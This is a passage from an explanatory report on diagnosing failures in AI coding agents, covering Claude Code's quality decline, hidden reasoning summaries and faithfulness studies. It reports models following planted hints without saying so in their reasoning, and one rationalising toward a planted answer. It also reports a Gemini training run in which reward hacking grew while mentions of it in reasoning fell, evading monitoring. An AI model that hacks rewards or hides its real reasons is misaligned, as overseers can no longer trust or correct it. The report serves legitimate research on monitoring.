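A trace of a run affected by any of these bugs would have shown the right model name, the right instructions and well-formed requests. It might have included the stray Thai characters, but not the server setting that produced them. Each of the 2026 faults, however, altered the request, so a full record of requests would have contained the effort setting, the instruction to discard reasoning and the line about length. Some users kept such records. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes one who captured 17,610 requests between Claude Code and the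 API from April 1 to April 8, while the reasoning bug was active.

Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. The evaluations they relied on also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

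The first public diagnosis was much narrower than the final one. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from late August that attributes 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 to an update of the software that runs the models.

### Changes in testing and remaining criticism

After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without reading more of users' conversations. Evaluations that call the API directly could not have caught the 2026 faults, because the API was working. Catching them requires testing the version of Claude Code that customers use, under conditions such as an hour's pause.

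The safeguards that Anthropic announced in April 2026 closely match its explanation of the decline. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. The company will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and engineers will continue to test lines of the prompt by removing them. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

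A gradual release could also supply the comparison that the audit lacked, if Anthropic randomly assigns users to the old and new versions. Anthropic would still need a measure that responds to the harm, and the audit proposes tracking how often users or their scripts have to tell Claude to keep working. Anthropic says that users' feedback and the specific, reproducible examples they posted enabled it to find the faults.

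Critics objected to the delay. An executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that the report came about seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the product to save scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied any link between the effort change and such a shortage. Cost did play some part, since Cherny had defended medium effort as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost, but that doesn't establish that a shortage prompted the change. The reason for the change also doesn't affect the diagnosis, because lower effort has the same effect on the code either way.

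Outside measurements of the decline are poor. Nolan cites the head of a security firm who put the drop in code quality at 47%, but she gives no details of the method. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures compare different models and differ by only one or two percentage points, so they are not evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

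InfoQ also describes a complaint that Anthropic's report does not address. Some users found that Claude Code was passing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. One warned that in automated work, a resulting error might not show up until three tasks later.

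## Whether written reasoning shows why an agent answered as it did

Evaluators can check a search result against labelled documents and a refund against the database. For reasoning, the evidence in a trace is the text the model wrote before answering, and a company may have that text, a summary of it or nothing. The audit of Claude Code could count the files Claude read and edited, but once the reasoning text disappeared, it could only use the length of encrypted strings to estimate how much Claude had reasoned.

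Even the full text may not explain the answer, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it chose for another reason. Suppose the passenger in the refund run had added that someone at the check-in desk promised her cash. The model pays her, and its reasoning cites only last year's policy. An engineer who reads this will replace the outdated policy page, but if the model paid her because of the promise, the next passenger who says she was promised cash may get it too. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

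### What developers receive

Anthropic gives developers only a summary of its current models' reasoning, written by a different model, according to *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omit the summary unless developers request it. The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can't read but send back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), and summaries began with Claude 4.

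OpenAI also hides the reasoning text of its hosted models from developers but reports how many tokens the reasoning used. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, says users see only a summary of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which every thinking step has an encrypted signature and an optional summary that may be empty. Developers who want the raw text can use an open model, such as the gpt-oss models covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

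For the refund run, a summary might read "the passenger cancelled within the refund period". The engineer couldn't tell from this whether the model had dismissed the date on the old page or never noticed it. If the summary contained a mistake, she also couldn't tell which of the two models had made it. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the reply may not help, because Anthropic's newer models can refuse such requests.

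Even a trace without any text can show whether Claude reasoned. When Claude can choose whether to reason and doesn't, the response contains no reasoning block, not even an empty one, so an engineer can tell a step with hidden reasoning from a step with none. Cherny found no reasoning on the turns where Claude Code had invented facts, and an airline could look for the same pattern without reading any of Claude's text.

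### Planting a hint

Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a particular wrong answer. One hint attributes that answer to a Stanford professor, and another falsely tells the model that it chose the answer in an earlier conversation.
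3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the faithfulness rate is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same rate in the Anthropic study, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length and detail are not signs that an explanation is faithful.

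Young's models did better. An LLM judge found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched to the hinted answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for the hint about an earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for a hint that presented the answer as stolen from the answer key (79.4%).

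Some of the switches probably happened by chance, which would make the lowest acknowledgment rate an underestimate. The weakest hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 switches followed it. If chance alone produces about that many, it also accounts for about 186 of the 650 switches that followed the hint about an earlier answer. The agent would then have acknowledged that hint in its reasoning for about half of the remaining switches.

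Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers and arguing differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it.

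### Three rates for one model

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. To explain the gap between his result and Anthropic's, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment.

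How often reasoning appears to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the grading method. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got acknowledgment rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest method counted only cases where the argument depended on the hint. The most lenient accepted any reasoning that contained a typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% under the strictest method and 97.3% under the most lenient.

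The lenient figure may be more useful to an engineer. She doesn't need an explicit statement that the model relied on the professor. Any mention of the professor in the reasoning gives her a possible cause, which she can test by rerunning the question without the hint. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's explanation is true needs the stricter standard.

Final answers contain much less of this evidence. Young searched for keywords and found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognized, but a reply to a multiple-choice question can be little more than a letter, so brevity could explain much of the gap. Either way, a company that stores only its assistant's replies will lose most of this evidence.

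Harmful hints may also be easier to find in written reasoning than helpful ones. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this result from one model holds more widely, written reasoning is more informative about wrong answers than about right ones, which would help with diagnosis.

### Hints that require a calculation

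None of Young's hints requires a calculation, so a model can follow them without writing anything down. A model produces each token in one pass through its network. But Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a harder task requires a calculation the model can't complete in one pass, it has to write out the intermediate steps, where a reader can see them.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this argument on 11 models, using 60 science questions per model that the model could already answer. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag above the question. A complex hint gave a calculation whose result stood for an option. For example, the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4 is 2, which stands for option C.

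The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

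This is the best recent evidence in favor of reading the reasoning, but Dhoot and colleagues don't state whether their judge read summaries for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, closed models whose providers withhold the raw text. A summary could easily omit a passing reference to a tag, but it would be less likely to omit the calculation that produced the answer. Summaries alone could therefore create some of the contrast between simple and complex hints. The three models with little or no contrast are all open models whose full reasoning anyone can read, which fits this explanation, though their training could also be the reason.

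A low score on complex hints can also mean that the model didn't use the hint, either because it couldn't do the calculation or because reasoning at length made it less likely to accept a planted answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models also differ in what they have to write down. Dhoot and colleagues compared accuracy on the calculations in the hints with and without written reasoning. On multiplication, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12, so Opus could do most of this multiplication without writing it out. Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. This is encouraging, but further training could change this habit.

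Changes in how models are built could also matter, because a model that can do more between written tokens has to write less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

Long agent runs include both kinds of step. A weaker model probably has to write down intermediate results to work out a refund on several tickets with different cancellation times. Relying on last year's page takes no calculation, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. The written reasoning is therefore least likely to explain the decision that mattered in the refund run.

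### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals without improving its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that only passes the tests.

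Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen far less. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only 10%, from 89 to 80. An engineer who tracked the problem by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was shrinking considerably when it was getting worse.

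In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the runs were small and not part of any production model. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

If an airline upgrades its model and the new version's reasoning contains fewer admissions of guessing, the model may be guessing less, or its training may have taught it to mention its guesses less often. The airline would have to compare the two versions' answers to find out.

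### Finding a mistake and explaining it

An engineer can use written reasoning to find a mistake without assuming that the reasoning is faithful. If the refund assistant had written that three days is less than 24 hours, she would see the error by reading it. If it had written that the policy allowed seven days, she could check this against the page. Young cites research by Lightman and colleagues showing that, in mathematics, checking each written step works better than judging only the final result. He also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring even when it isn't entirely faithful.

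Explaining why the model made the mistake is harder. Dhoot and colleagues give an example from OLMo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. At one stage, the model sometimes worked out an answer, found that it conflicted with the planted one, and then looked for an argument that led to the planted answer. On one physics problem, it concluded that the question must be about a slightly different product and presented this as resolving its confusion. An engineer might record this as a misread question, even though the planted answer had prompted the new reading.

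Even then, the reasoning often named the planted information. At the end of OLMo's training, it did so in 76% of the answers that the judge classed as hiding the hint's influence. A reader with a list of everything in the prompt could have identified that information as a possible cause to test.

The engineer can test a lead like this by comparing edited and unedited replays. In the refund run, she would remove the passenger's claim about a promise and see whether the assistant pays cash less often. Somebody has to suspect the claim before it can be tested, and reading the reasoning takes little effort and helps find possible causes.

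Another useful experiment would be to edit the reasoning, which could show whether a mistake in it affected the answer. Young describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task, so correcting a visible mistake may not change the final answer.

Outside developers can't run this test on a current Claude model because they have to return the reasoning blocks unchanged, and Anthropic's software ignores any text they write into an empty block. They can instead edit the policy page, the passenger's message or the instructions, and see whether the answer changes.

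OpenAI's newer models can reuse reasoning from earlier turns, but only within the same model family. If an engineer uses a model from another family to replay the second half of a conversation, the API silently drops the earlier reasoning, much as the bug in Claude Code did. A worse answer could then come from either the new model or the missing reasoning.

An open model avoids these restrictions. The engineer can read and edit its full reasoning, and she can examine its activations, as researchers did with the probes that pick out failing steps. But such a probe only shows her which step failed, and she would still have to find out why the model went wrong there.
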